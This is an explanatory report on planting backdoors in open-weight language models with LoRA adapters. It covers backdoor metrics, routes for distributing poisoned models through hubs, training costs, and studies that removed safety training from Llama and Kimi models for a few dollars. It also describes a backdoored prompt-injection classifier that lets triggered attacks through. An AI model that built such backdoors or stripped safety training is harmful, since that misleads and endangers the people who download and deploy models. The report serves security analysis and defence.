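# Backdooring open-weight language models with LoRA: what it costs and what the evidence shows

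## LoRA, backdoors and how open models are shared

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Alibaba, OpenAI, IBM and others publish such models. Many more people retrain them for narrower jobs and upload the results to model hubs, which are public sites for sharing models, such as Hugging Face, the best known. Users of a hub often know little about an uploader beyond an account name and what the uploader wrote on the model's page. An uploader could plant a hidden behaviour in a model that others will download. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports doing this to five well-known models, working alone with a single GPU (the type of processor that does most AI computation) and training each model for between 14 minutes and a few hours.

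LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way of retraining a model with little compute by learning a small update to it. Developers routinely use it for legitimate purposes. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, describes it as the standard way to customise a large language model and says public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA files.

### The update W + BA

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into two parts: the weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that uses them to produce text. Most of the weights are in matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, h = Wx. To set the entries of W, a training program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

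Fine-tuning trains a published model, called the base model, further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. If every weight can change, fine-tuning produces a second model as large as the first. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, each such copy takes up 350 GB.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W alone and learning only a correction to it:

h = Wx + BAx

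Suppose W takes in d_in numbers and puts out d_out. Then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank and is small. A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands those to d_out numbers, and the layer adds the result to the output of the frozen W. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training then changes only A and B.

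The product BA has the same shape as W, so the correction can change every entry of W. The changes aren't independent, because every row of BA is a weighted sum of the same r rows of A.

This restriction reduces the number of parameters to train. A has r × d_in parameters and B has r × d_out, so LoRA trains r(d_in + d_out) parameters, compared with d_in × d_out for the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same comparison. For a 4096 by 4096 layer at rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% of the full matrix's 16,777,216. At a fixed rank, this share falls as matrices grow, because LoRA's parameter count grows with the sum of the two dimensions and the full matrix's grows with their product.

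The result is similar for a whole model. Mistral-7B has 7.24 billion parameters, and the blog post *Sleeper agents* calculates that rank-16 updates to seven matrices in each of its 32 layers contain 41.9 million trained parameters, equal to 0.58% of the model's total.

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change, and their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, compared with a full rank of 12,288. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. The results don't show whether an update of such low rank can also hold a hidden behaviour alongside a useful one.

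### Adapters and merged checkpoints

Someone who has trained a LoRA update can share it in two forms. The first is an adapter, a small file holding just the A and B matrices. Hu and colleagues got a GPT-3 adapter down to 35 MB, a ten-thousandth of the full model's size. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives about 10 MB for an adapter for Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with 14 GB for the full model. An adapter's size depends on the rank and on how many matrices get an update.

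An adapter does nothing without its base model. *PEFT checkpoint format*, the documentation for Hugging Face's adapter software, lists three files: the adapter's weights, a configuration file, and a description page known as a model card. The configuration file normally names the base model. It also has a field for the base model's exact version, but this field is empty in both of the documentation's examples. The uploader can write anything in the model card, which isn't needed to load the adapter.

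The second form is a merged checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights, and merging means computing W + BA once and saving the sum. The sum has the same shape as W, so the merged model runs as fast as the base and looks like any other full-size model. Hugging Face warns that after merging, a user can no longer switch the adapter off or separate it from the base. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the original W, but a person who downloads the merged file doesn't have B or A.

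### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure it

A backdoor is a behaviour trained or edited into a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds in its glossary that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model's everyday performance would suffer and its users would grow suspicious. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a theme or a switch from one language to another, so *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats triggers as conditional patterns. The paper also distinguishes backdoors from what it calls safety alignment drift, in which further fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals in general. Drift needs no trigger, and a user can often find it by making a few requests that the model ought to refuse.

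Three numbers describe how well a backdoor works:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears.
- Leakage is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway.
- Clean accuracy is the model's ordinary score on its ordinary task, with no trigger in sight.

An attacker wants the first high, the second near zero and the third unchanged.

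None of these measures is quite as simple as it sounds. Lelle trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which smuggle instructions into an AI system. The backdoor made the classifier pass an injection as harmless. An adapter trained without poisoned examples (those that teach the hidden behaviour) still had an attack success rate of 1.7%, because it mistook one of the 60 triggered injections for a harmless prompt. A success rate therefore means little without the rate for a clean model. Leakage is hard to measure for a different reason. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor too, so a tester has to decide whether to count these as triggers or as ordinary inputs. A leakage figure of zero covers only the untriggered inputs that were tested.

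Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors for a simple reason. If a share p of the test questions contains the trigger, the benchmark score is

score = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy on triggered inputs

If the trigger is rare and the tester does not know it, p is zero, so the second term vanishes and the score equals the clean accuracy. A well-made backdoor leaves standard metrics unchanged, though NIST notes that they do reveal poisoning that degrades a model on every input.

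In experiments, backdoored adapters have performed about as well as clean ones. Liu and colleagues made two backdoored versions of a maths adapter for Llama-2-7B. One gave negative answers about Joe Biden, and the other mentioned Amazon in replies to questions about OpenAI. On MathQA, a benchmark of maths problems, the base model scored 27.7%, the clean adapter 30.2%, and the backdoored versions 29.3% and 29.9%. Anyone who checked would have seen the improvement over the base model that the adapter's page promised. With a coding adapter, one backdoored version scored higher than the clean one, 22.0% to 19.8%, which is presumably noise. Llama-2 is an old model and these scores are low, but Lelle found the same pattern in 2026 with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its accuracy on clean inputs was 95.7% both without a backdoor and with one that fired on every triggered input.

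Testing the model by hand does not help much more. A user who sends 300 varied, ordinary prompts and sees nothing odd can be about 95% confident that leakage on prompts of that type is below 1%. But the user learns nothing about the attack success rate, because none of the prompts contained the trigger.

### The attacker's position and the downloader's

An attacker can reach downloaders in roughly four ways, and each gives control over different things.

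| Attacker | Controls | Cannot change | What the downloader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an adapter | Training data and method, the adapter's weights, the model card | The base model's weights, the user's own software and prompts | The base model's hash; behaviour with the adapter on and off |
| Publishes a merged checkpoint | Every weight in the model, the model card | The user's own software and prompts | The difference from the base model, if the publisher named the true one |
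| Impersonates a trusted publisher | Everything in a look-alike account | The real publisher's files | The account's exact name and whether the hub has verified it; the real publisher's hashes |
| Takes over an account or an abandoned name | Every file under the genuine name from then on | Copies that people already hold | The new file's hash against an earlier copy |

A hash here is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anything in the file changes.

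Lelle assumes the attacker publishes the adapter and can test it as much as they like before uploading it. An attacker who cannot type into the victim's model needs the trigger to get there some other way. If the trigger is a topic or a type of work, users will supply it themselves. If the model reads text from outsiders, the attacker can send it. In Lelle's example of the second case, a developer downloads the injection classifier to guard an application, and anyone who knows the trigger can get past the guard by putting it in their own message.

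Attackers who use impersonation or takeover don't have to earn downloads. In PoisonGPT, a demonstration that Mada describes, researchers uploaded to a public hub a model that output a planted falsehood and looked just like the real one. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a case study, reports that a researcher registered an unverified organisation account under a company's name, and employees of that company found it and joined.

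Attackers can also exploit abandoned author names. Software fetches a model from Hugging Face by the author's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks found that when an author deleted their account, anyone could register the name again and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that still used that address would then fetch the new model. The problem is worse if the author transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users see no interruption. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model at the old address, the redirect stops and software fetches the stranger's model without failing. Saraf and Balassiano used this method to get their own models deployed on model catalogues run by Google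 and Microsoft. Google now scans daily for models whose author's account no longer exists.

Lelle's list of what a downloader has includes the adapter's weights, the base model's weights, the claimed task, and the freedom to run any input and look at the output. The downloader lacks the training data, the trigger, and any independent knowledge of who the publisher is, which would settle whether the model has a backdoor. A hash proves that two files are identical, so it can catch a swapped file but not a backdoor that was already in the publisher's original. Subtracting the base model from a merged checkpoint shows which weights changed, but fine-tuning always changes some weights, so a change alone doesn't indicate a backdoor. A downloader would need provenance, a verifiable record of where a checkpoint came from and what people did to it, and a model card written by the publisher doesn't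 provide that.

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors and recommends it as one layer of defence among several. Further safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed in 2024 that a backdoor can survive it.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights and malware in the files

Security reports often use "malicious model" for two different things. One is malware in a model's files, which runs on the user's machine as soon as someone loads the model. Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated this type on the Google and Microsoft platforms, where their uploaded models opened a remote connection to the machines that loaded them. The other is a backdoor in the weights, which Microsoft calls model poisoning. This type involves no foreign code. The model produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger appears, and any harm comes from what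 people or other programs do with that output.

Malware scanners and safer file formats protect against malicious code in model files, but not against backdoors in the weights. Older adapter files use pickle, a Python storage format with known security holes. Hugging Face's software now saves to safetensors by default, which the company describes as a secure alternative. Both formats store the same weights, so a backdoored adapter saved as safetensors is still backdoored and can pass every malware check. NIST also thinks that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but that poisoned weights need new methods.

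Terminology adds to the confusion. In a passage on supply chains, NIST uses "model poisoning" for components that contain malicious code. Any count of malicious models on a hub therefore needs to be checked for which type it covers.

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes an attack on the text distributed with a model. This text often includes a chat template, which wraps around the user's message before the model sees it, along with system prompts and instructions for using tools. An attacker who edits these can change how the model behaves without changing its weights. Malware scanners are unlikely to flag such text, and a test of the weights alone would not find the change. A person can, however, open a template and read it, which is not practical with a weight matrix.

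## The cost of a LoRA training run: memory, compute and price

A LoRA run takes the same memory, compute and money whether the adapter teaches a model to summarise contracts or hides a backdoor in it, because the GPU does the same arithmetic either way. Figures for ordinary fine-tuning therefore give an estimate of what an attack takes to train. The estimate starts with memory, which determines what hardware can run the training.

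### Memory

A GPU that trains a model has to hold much more than the model's weights. For every weight that can change, the training program computes a gradient, a number for how the error would respond to a small change in that weight. An optimiser then uses the gradient to decide how far to move the weight. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks it down:

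- 2 bytes for the weight, stored at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy of the weight, which keeps rounding from swallowing small updates
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, at 32 bits each

*ZeRO* gives the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights fill only 3 GB, yet a 32 GB GPU could not train it. The 16 bytes per parameter add up to 24 GB, and the GPU also has to store intermediate results.

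LoRA avoids nearly all of this. A frozen weight needs no gradient, no 32-bit copy and no running averages, so it takes up only 2 bytes. Each entry of A and B still needs the full 16 bytes, but there are few of them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, an adapter with 0.6% as many parameters has 48 million, which take up about 0.8 GB.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrank the frozen part further by storing it at 4 bits per weight. It splits the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block to a common range, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 fixed values. These values are closer together near zero, where most trained weights lie. When a layer runs, the program converts its weights back to 16 bits, multiplies them by the input, and adds the output of the adapter, which stays at 16 bits. Rounding loses information, but Dettmers and colleagues found that models trained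 this way matched ones fine-tuned at 16 bits.

The table gives the memory for the weights and everything attached to them, leaving out the adapter and the intermediate results.

| Parameters | Full fine-tuning (16 bytes each) | LoRA, base at 16 bits (2 bytes each) | QLoRA, base at 4 bits (half a byte each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB |
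| 120 billion | 1,920 GB | 240 GB | 60 GB |

A common data-centre GPU has 80 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model would use all the memory on 14 of these GPUs, while QLoRA needs only one.

Real runs need more memory than these minimums. By the half-byte rule, a 65-billion-parameter model should take 32.5 GB at 4 bits, but the one Dettmers and colleagues trained took 41 GB. Their 7-billion-parameter base took 5 GB instead of 3.5 GB. If a 120-billion-parameter model exceeded the rule by about a quarter, as the 65-billion one did, it would need 75 GB, which would barely fit on an 80 GB card.

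The QLoRA paper puts full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model at over 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. The table's rule gives a higher figure because it also counts a 32-bit copy of the weights. The difference barely affects the comparison with QLoRA, which fine-tuned the same model in under 48 GB.

The intermediate values computed during training can take up more memory than the adapter. When Dettmers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one example at a time, the adapter's parameters took 26 MB and its intermediate values took 567 MB. Gradient checkpointing, which discards these values and recomputes them when needed, cut them to 18 MB per example. Longer texts and larger batches increase this figure. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) gives practical memory requirements of about 20 to 30 GB for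 LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model and about 12 GB for QLoRA.

### Compute

The time a run takes depends on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual rule that a model with N parameters needs about 6N operations per training token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes 2N operations because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which produces the gradients, takes about twice as many because, according to *CWM* (2025), it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs to each layer.

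The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. *CWM* puts attention at another 6SdL operations per token, where S is the length of the text, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that adds less than 1% when texts are 512 tokens long and 54% when they are 32,768 tokens long. So the rule works for short training examples but underestimates the compute needed for long documents.

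LoRA skips part of the backward pass. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from an AI company that sells hosted LoRA training, counts the saving for a square weight matrix with n rows and n columns. Full fine-tuning takes 3n² multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition):

1. n² to compute the layer's output
2. n² to pass the gradient back to the layer's input
3. n² to compute the gradient of W itself

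For an n × n weight matrix W, LoRA computes the forward pass and the gradient for the layer's input, but skips the gradient for W because W never changes. The adapter matrices A and B add 6nr multiply-adds at rank r, for a total of 2n² + 6nr, compared with 3n² for full fine-tuning. With n = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA takes 67.4% of the compute of full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the result, also gives about 67%. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so full fine-tuning takes 6 operations per parameter per token and LoRA slightly more than 4.

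LoRA thus saves only a third of the arithmetic but cuts memory by a factor of 8 at 16 bits and 32 at 4 bits. The saving in arithmetic would disappear if LoRA needed more training text to learn the same thing. Thinking Machines tested this with Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but fell behind on datasets that exceeded the adapter's capacity.

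Suppose someone trains an adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters on 7.5 million tokens, which is about 15,000 passages of 500 tokens. The work is

(4 to 6) × 8 × 10⁹ × 7.5 × 10⁶ = 2.4 to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training programs run well below that, partly because the processor waits for data. At 30% of peak, the run takes 13 to 20 minutes.

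Published figures agree with this estimate to within a factor of a few. Nvidia's older A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so the same arithmetic gives about 43 minutes. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) estimates that an A100 can train an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model at 14 million tokens an hour, and at that rate the job would take 32 minutes. The shortest backdoor run that Mada reports took 14 minutes.

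A dataset of this size is realistic for ordinary fine-tuning. Dettmers and colleagues trained a better chatbot on about 9,000 well-chosen examples than on 450,000 from another collection.

Pretraining, the original training of the base model, takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Thinking Machines describes today's leading models as pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, two to three million times as many as the fine-tuning run. This would take the same GPU 76 years and cost about $2.7 million at late-2026 rental prices. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model pays none of this, because its developer already has. The fine-tuning run also falls far below the compute thresholds in laws on AI models.

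### Prices in late 2026

Someone who needs a GPU for 20 minutes can rent one. Together AI's *Pricing* lists an H100 at $3.99 an hour on demand, or $2.00 an hour if the customer accepts that the company may take the machine back at any time. The worked example therefore costs between $0.89 and $1.33 on demand, and about half that at the lower rate.

The other option is a hosted service, where the customer uploads training data and pays per token, and the company handles the hardware. Thinking Machines runs one called Tinker, which trains only LoRA adapters. According to Huynh, this is cheap to offer because many customers can train their own adapters against a single copy of the base model in memory.

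Large open models are now mostly mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and uses 5 billion at a time. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion and uses 32 billion. Compute depends on the parameters in use, so training an adapter on gpt-oss-120b takes less compute per token than training one on a conventional 8-billion-parameter model. Memory depends on all the parameters, since the next token may need a different set.

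The table shows the price of the 7.5-million-token run at the rates in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and at Together AI's rates, both from autumn 2026. The operation counts are based on 4 operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Operations | Thinking Machines | Together AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion class (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | $3.30 | $4.00 |
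| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | not offered | $15.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | $5.53 | $18.75 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | $36.30 | $112.50 |

The $4.00 is a minimum charge. At Together AI's rate of $0.34 per million tokens the job would otherwise come to $2.55.

For small models, hosted training costs more than the raw GPU time. Huynh estimates $0.09 per million tokens on a rented A100, against $0.44 at Thinking Machines. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out GPUs and has an interest in that comparison, but the H100 figures above, at $0.12 to $0.18 per million, are also below the hosted price. Renters also pay for the GPU while debugging and downloading, and Huynh estimates that hosting is cheaper for anyone who would use the GPU less than about 40 to 50% of the time.

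### Three budgets

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 24 GB of memory, which is plenty for training an 8-billion-parameter model with QLoRA but tight for the same model at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues found that a 33-billion-parameter model did not quite fit in 24 GB, so they let the program move optimiser data to the computer's main memory when usage spiked. They trained that model on a single consumer GPU in under 12 hours. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, 109 hours on rented RTX 4090s cost $88.60, or about 81 cents an hour. At that rate, if the card is a third as fast as an H100, the worked example takes 40 to 60 minutes and costs less than a dollar.

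**One 80 GB GPU** is enough for a conventional model of 70 billion parameters at 4 bits. Training on the 7.5 million tokens takes 2.1 to 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is two to three hours on an H100 at 30% of peak and costs about $8 to $12. The same card might have just enough memory for gpt-oss-120b.

A trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.6 fills 500 GB at 4 bits, before any overhead. Holding it takes at least seven 80 GB GPUs, and more realistically eight, which rent for about $32 an hour at Together AI's on-demand rate. The renter is paying mainly for memory. The model uses only 32 billion parameters for each token, so one H100 would have enough computing power to finish the run's arithmetic in under an hour. Most people would find a hosted service easier, at $36 to $113 for the run. Thinking Machines charges $32 per million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters,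 so the same dataset would cost $240.

All these sums cover a single run that works the first time.

### From one run to a whole project

Projects include trial runs, failures and unpublished experiments. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* is unusual in reporting everything its researchers paid for. The main experiment's training runs took 45 of the 109 GPU-hours, and pilots, data generation, follow-up experiments, setup and downloads took the rest. Earlier pilots took another 8.65 hours on a laptop. The whole project used about 2.4 times the GPU time of its main runs but still cost under $90.

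Development runs can cost much more than the final experiments. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI agents, estimates about $14,000 for its main experiments and about $80,000 with development runs included. It isn't a LoRA study, and most of its cost came from running large models rather than training them, so the dollar figures don't carry over. Still, the reported cost of a "final run" may be a small share of what a team spent. Huynh mentions a much cheaper project, a published tutorial that fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for about $25, including failed runs.

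Data can be cheap if a model writes it. Generating and cleaning a set of safety training data for *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning, took about 13 minutes on one H100. That would cost less than a dollar at Together AI's price, and the researchers could reuse the data for several tasks. Writing all 7.5 million tokens of the worked example with gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.50 for output tokens at Together AI's rate. Human-written or human-checked data costs far more, and these prices don't show whether model-written data is good enough for a given job.

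Testing often costs more than training. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a study of another safety method, reports how long its evaluations took on two H200s, the successor to the H100. General benchmarks of knowledge and maths took about 1 to 3 hours for each model and method. A test of how often a model complies with harmful requests took 6 to 54 minutes, depending on the model. At $5.99 an hour per GPU, the general benchmarks alone cost about $12 to $36, compared with about a dollar for training the 8-billion-parameter example. Anyone checking whether a fine-tuned model still works faces this cost, including an attacker who wants it to pass for a useful one.

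Few papers report the cost of labour. The best recent figure comes from attempts to remove the safety training of open models. Researchers have published budgets for such attempts since 2023.

### Undoing safety training, 2023 to 2026

Meta invested heavily in safety training to teach its Llama 2-Chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid this training with one GPU and a budget of less than $200, using LoRA on a quantised base. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of requests on two refusal benchmarks and kept its scores on two general benchmarks.

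A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported the same result for Meta's next generation, Llama 3, at a far lower price. The 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50, and the 8-billion one took 5 minutes on an A100 and cost less than 50 cents. Newer techniques cut these times to 30 minutes for the larger model and one minute for the smaller. A free GPU on Google Colab handled the smaller model in half an hour. According to *Badllama 3*, the GPU time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

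The newest comparable figure is for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a much larger model with about a trillion parameters. Researchers from Constellation, Brown, Imperial College London and other institutions evaluated its safety. The summary *Kimi K2.5* reports that one tester, with under $500 of compute and about ten hours of work, cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its core capabilities. At $50 an hour, the tester's time would cost about $500, the same as the upper limit on compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model costs only about a dollar, so labour would make up nearly all of the total cost.

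These prices are not directly comparable. The $200 was a ceiling for work on several models, the $2.50 paid for one run, and the $500 covered a model about 14 times the size of the earlier ones. They are also the costs of removing refusals, not of planting a backdoor. Still, they show that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model for a few dollars was already possible in 2024, and that fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model is within an individual's budget.

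### What has become cheaper, and what has not

Better methods brought the largest savings. QLoRA cut the memory for a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, so training needs one GPU instead of a rack, whatever GPUs cost. The time needed to strip safety training fell by orders of magnitude within two years. LoRA still takes 4 operations per parameter per token, but mixture-of-experts models use fewer parameters for each token.

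GPU rental prices fell for two years and then began to rise. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, reports that H100 prices fell from $8 an hour in 2023 to under $2 on some resale markets by October 2024. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, an index that gives more weight to the large cloud companies fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.82 in January 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers then booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026, and on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April, although most people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

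By autumn the price of renting an H100 had risen 35% since January, and the price of an H200 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A 35% rise from $2.82 gives about $3.80, close to Together AI's $3.99. Purchase prices have risen too. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, launched at about $8,565 in March 2025 and now lists at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The research firm TrendForce expects memory chips to stay scarce through 2027.

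Huynh reports that in July 2026 Thinking Machines raised its training prices by about 10% and its text-generation prices by about 50%, citing rising compute costs. The training price for gpt-oss-120b rose more steeply, from $0.52 to $0.737 per million tokens. Testing a model and producing synthetic data both require generating text, so the higher generation prices affect the parts of a project that already cost more than the training.

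If the price of an H100 doubled again, the worked example would cost about a dollar more, so higher prices do little to deter someone who needs one adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model. They matter more to people who train the largest models or run hundreds of experiments.

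## Theory: how much hidden behaviour a low-rank update can hold

A cheap training run is useful to an attacker only if the resulting update can hold both a useful skill and a hidden rule. Most theory about small updates concerns ordinary fine-tuning, and it suggests that a simple backdoor should fit easily. One theoretical paper concludes that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does, which seems to conflict with this.

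### Room in an adapter

Thinking Machines compares the number of bits an adapter can store with the number in the training data. In earlier experiments on synthetic data, neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained for long enough. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, so it can store about 6 million bits. A language model's loss on text it has not trained on is usually around 1 bit per token, and the total loss over a dataset is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to memorise it. The 7.5-million-token dataset from the cost estimates therefore takes at most about 7.5 million bits to memorise, which is slightly more than a rank-1 adapter could store but less than a tenth of what a rank-16 adapter could.

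A backdoor adds almost nothing to this total. Lelle's injection classifier answers with one of two labels, so the answers in 25 poisoned examples add 25 bits. This is a crude estimate because learning a general rule takes less capacity than memorising a dataset, and Thinking Machines treats the capacity actually needed as an open question.

### Intrinsic dimension

A tighter estimate comes from asking how few numbers a training run has to adjust. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a way to measure this. Freeze all of a model's parameters at their starting values θ₀ and train only a short list of d new numbers, z, which a fixed random matrix P spreads across all the parameters:

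θ = θ₀ + Pz

Then repeat with different values of d. The measured intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary training.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to language models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 to spot duplicate questions. BERT-Base, a smaller and weaker model, needed 1,608 and 8,030. Aghajanyan et al. also trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured this count every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily as pretraining went on. They interpret the count as the length of the shortest description of a task, given everything the model has already learned.

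By that standard a simple backdoor should be short, because it links a context the model can recognise to an output it can already produce. This is an inference, because Aghajanyan and colleagues measured only ordinary tasks.

The measurements also allow some tolerance. If full training reaches 85%, a score of 76.5% counts as a match. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) warns that the estimate depends on the chosen tolerance and on the optimiser, and is not the intrinsic dimension itself. A dimension of 207 does not translate into a LoRA rank, because the random matrix P moves every weight in the model, while LoRA limits the change in each layer to r directions.

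### Abilities the model already has

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained rank-8 adapters on 18 language models and split what each adapter adds into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement. They then trained one constant vector per layer directly, and this matched LoRA, with a mean accuracy of 74.6% against 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors had 40,000 parameters and the adapter had 9.2 million. Since the vectors are the same for every input, any difference between two answers must come from the frozen model.

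Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, that an update applied identically to every input can still produce a backdoor. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to pick risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Their update was a single vector, added at the last token of every prompt whether or not the trigger was there. The model still chose according to the trigger, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

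Wang and colleagues explain the trigger's effect through attention, which matches a query computed from the current token against keys computed from earlier ones. They propose that the trigger's tokens already carry information that favours risky answers, and that the vector shifts the last token's query so that it picks up this information. When they restored the base model's queries, the trigger stopped working, though they call this evidence preliminary. The model also failed the harder test of reporting that it had a backdoor, but so did a model with an ordinary LoRA adapter.

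A very small adapter can sometimes match a much larger one. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could describe behaviours they had been trained to show, using either a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one layer or a rank-32 adapter on every layer. The small adapter scored 100%, 85%, 66% and 56% in four settings, and the large one scored 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%. The researchers picked the best layer for each setting, which favours the small adapter.

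The base model can supply everything except the pairing of a particular trigger with a particular behaviour. Gröger and colleagues' closest tests of this are a letter cipher and a lookup table, whose arbitrary rules come only from the training data. On these tasks, the constant part of LoRA kept 74% of the gain, compared with 92% for rules the model could already follow, such as repeating the last word of the input. Arbitrary pairings therefore rely more on the input-specific part of the update. They still fit in a small update, since one vector per layer, trained directly on the cipher or the table, did as well as LoRA.

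### Behaviour that does not fit

Some behaviour is too complicated for a small update to hold. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to lead a customer through procedures with many branches, and an AI judge scored the models' success from 1 to 5.

| Procedure | Steps | Model size | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
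| Video-call support | 14 | 8 billion | 4.50 | 3.99 | 4.14 |
| Travel booking | 14 | 3 billion | 4.11 | 2.54 | 2.10 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 8 billion | 4.47 | 1.90 | 2.10 |

In travel booking, the LoRA models finished more than 95% of conversations but skipped decisions or left out information. Dennis and colleagues also calculated that even the best possible rank-128 approximation of the weight changes from full fine-tuning would capture only 43% to 51% of them, measured by squared size.

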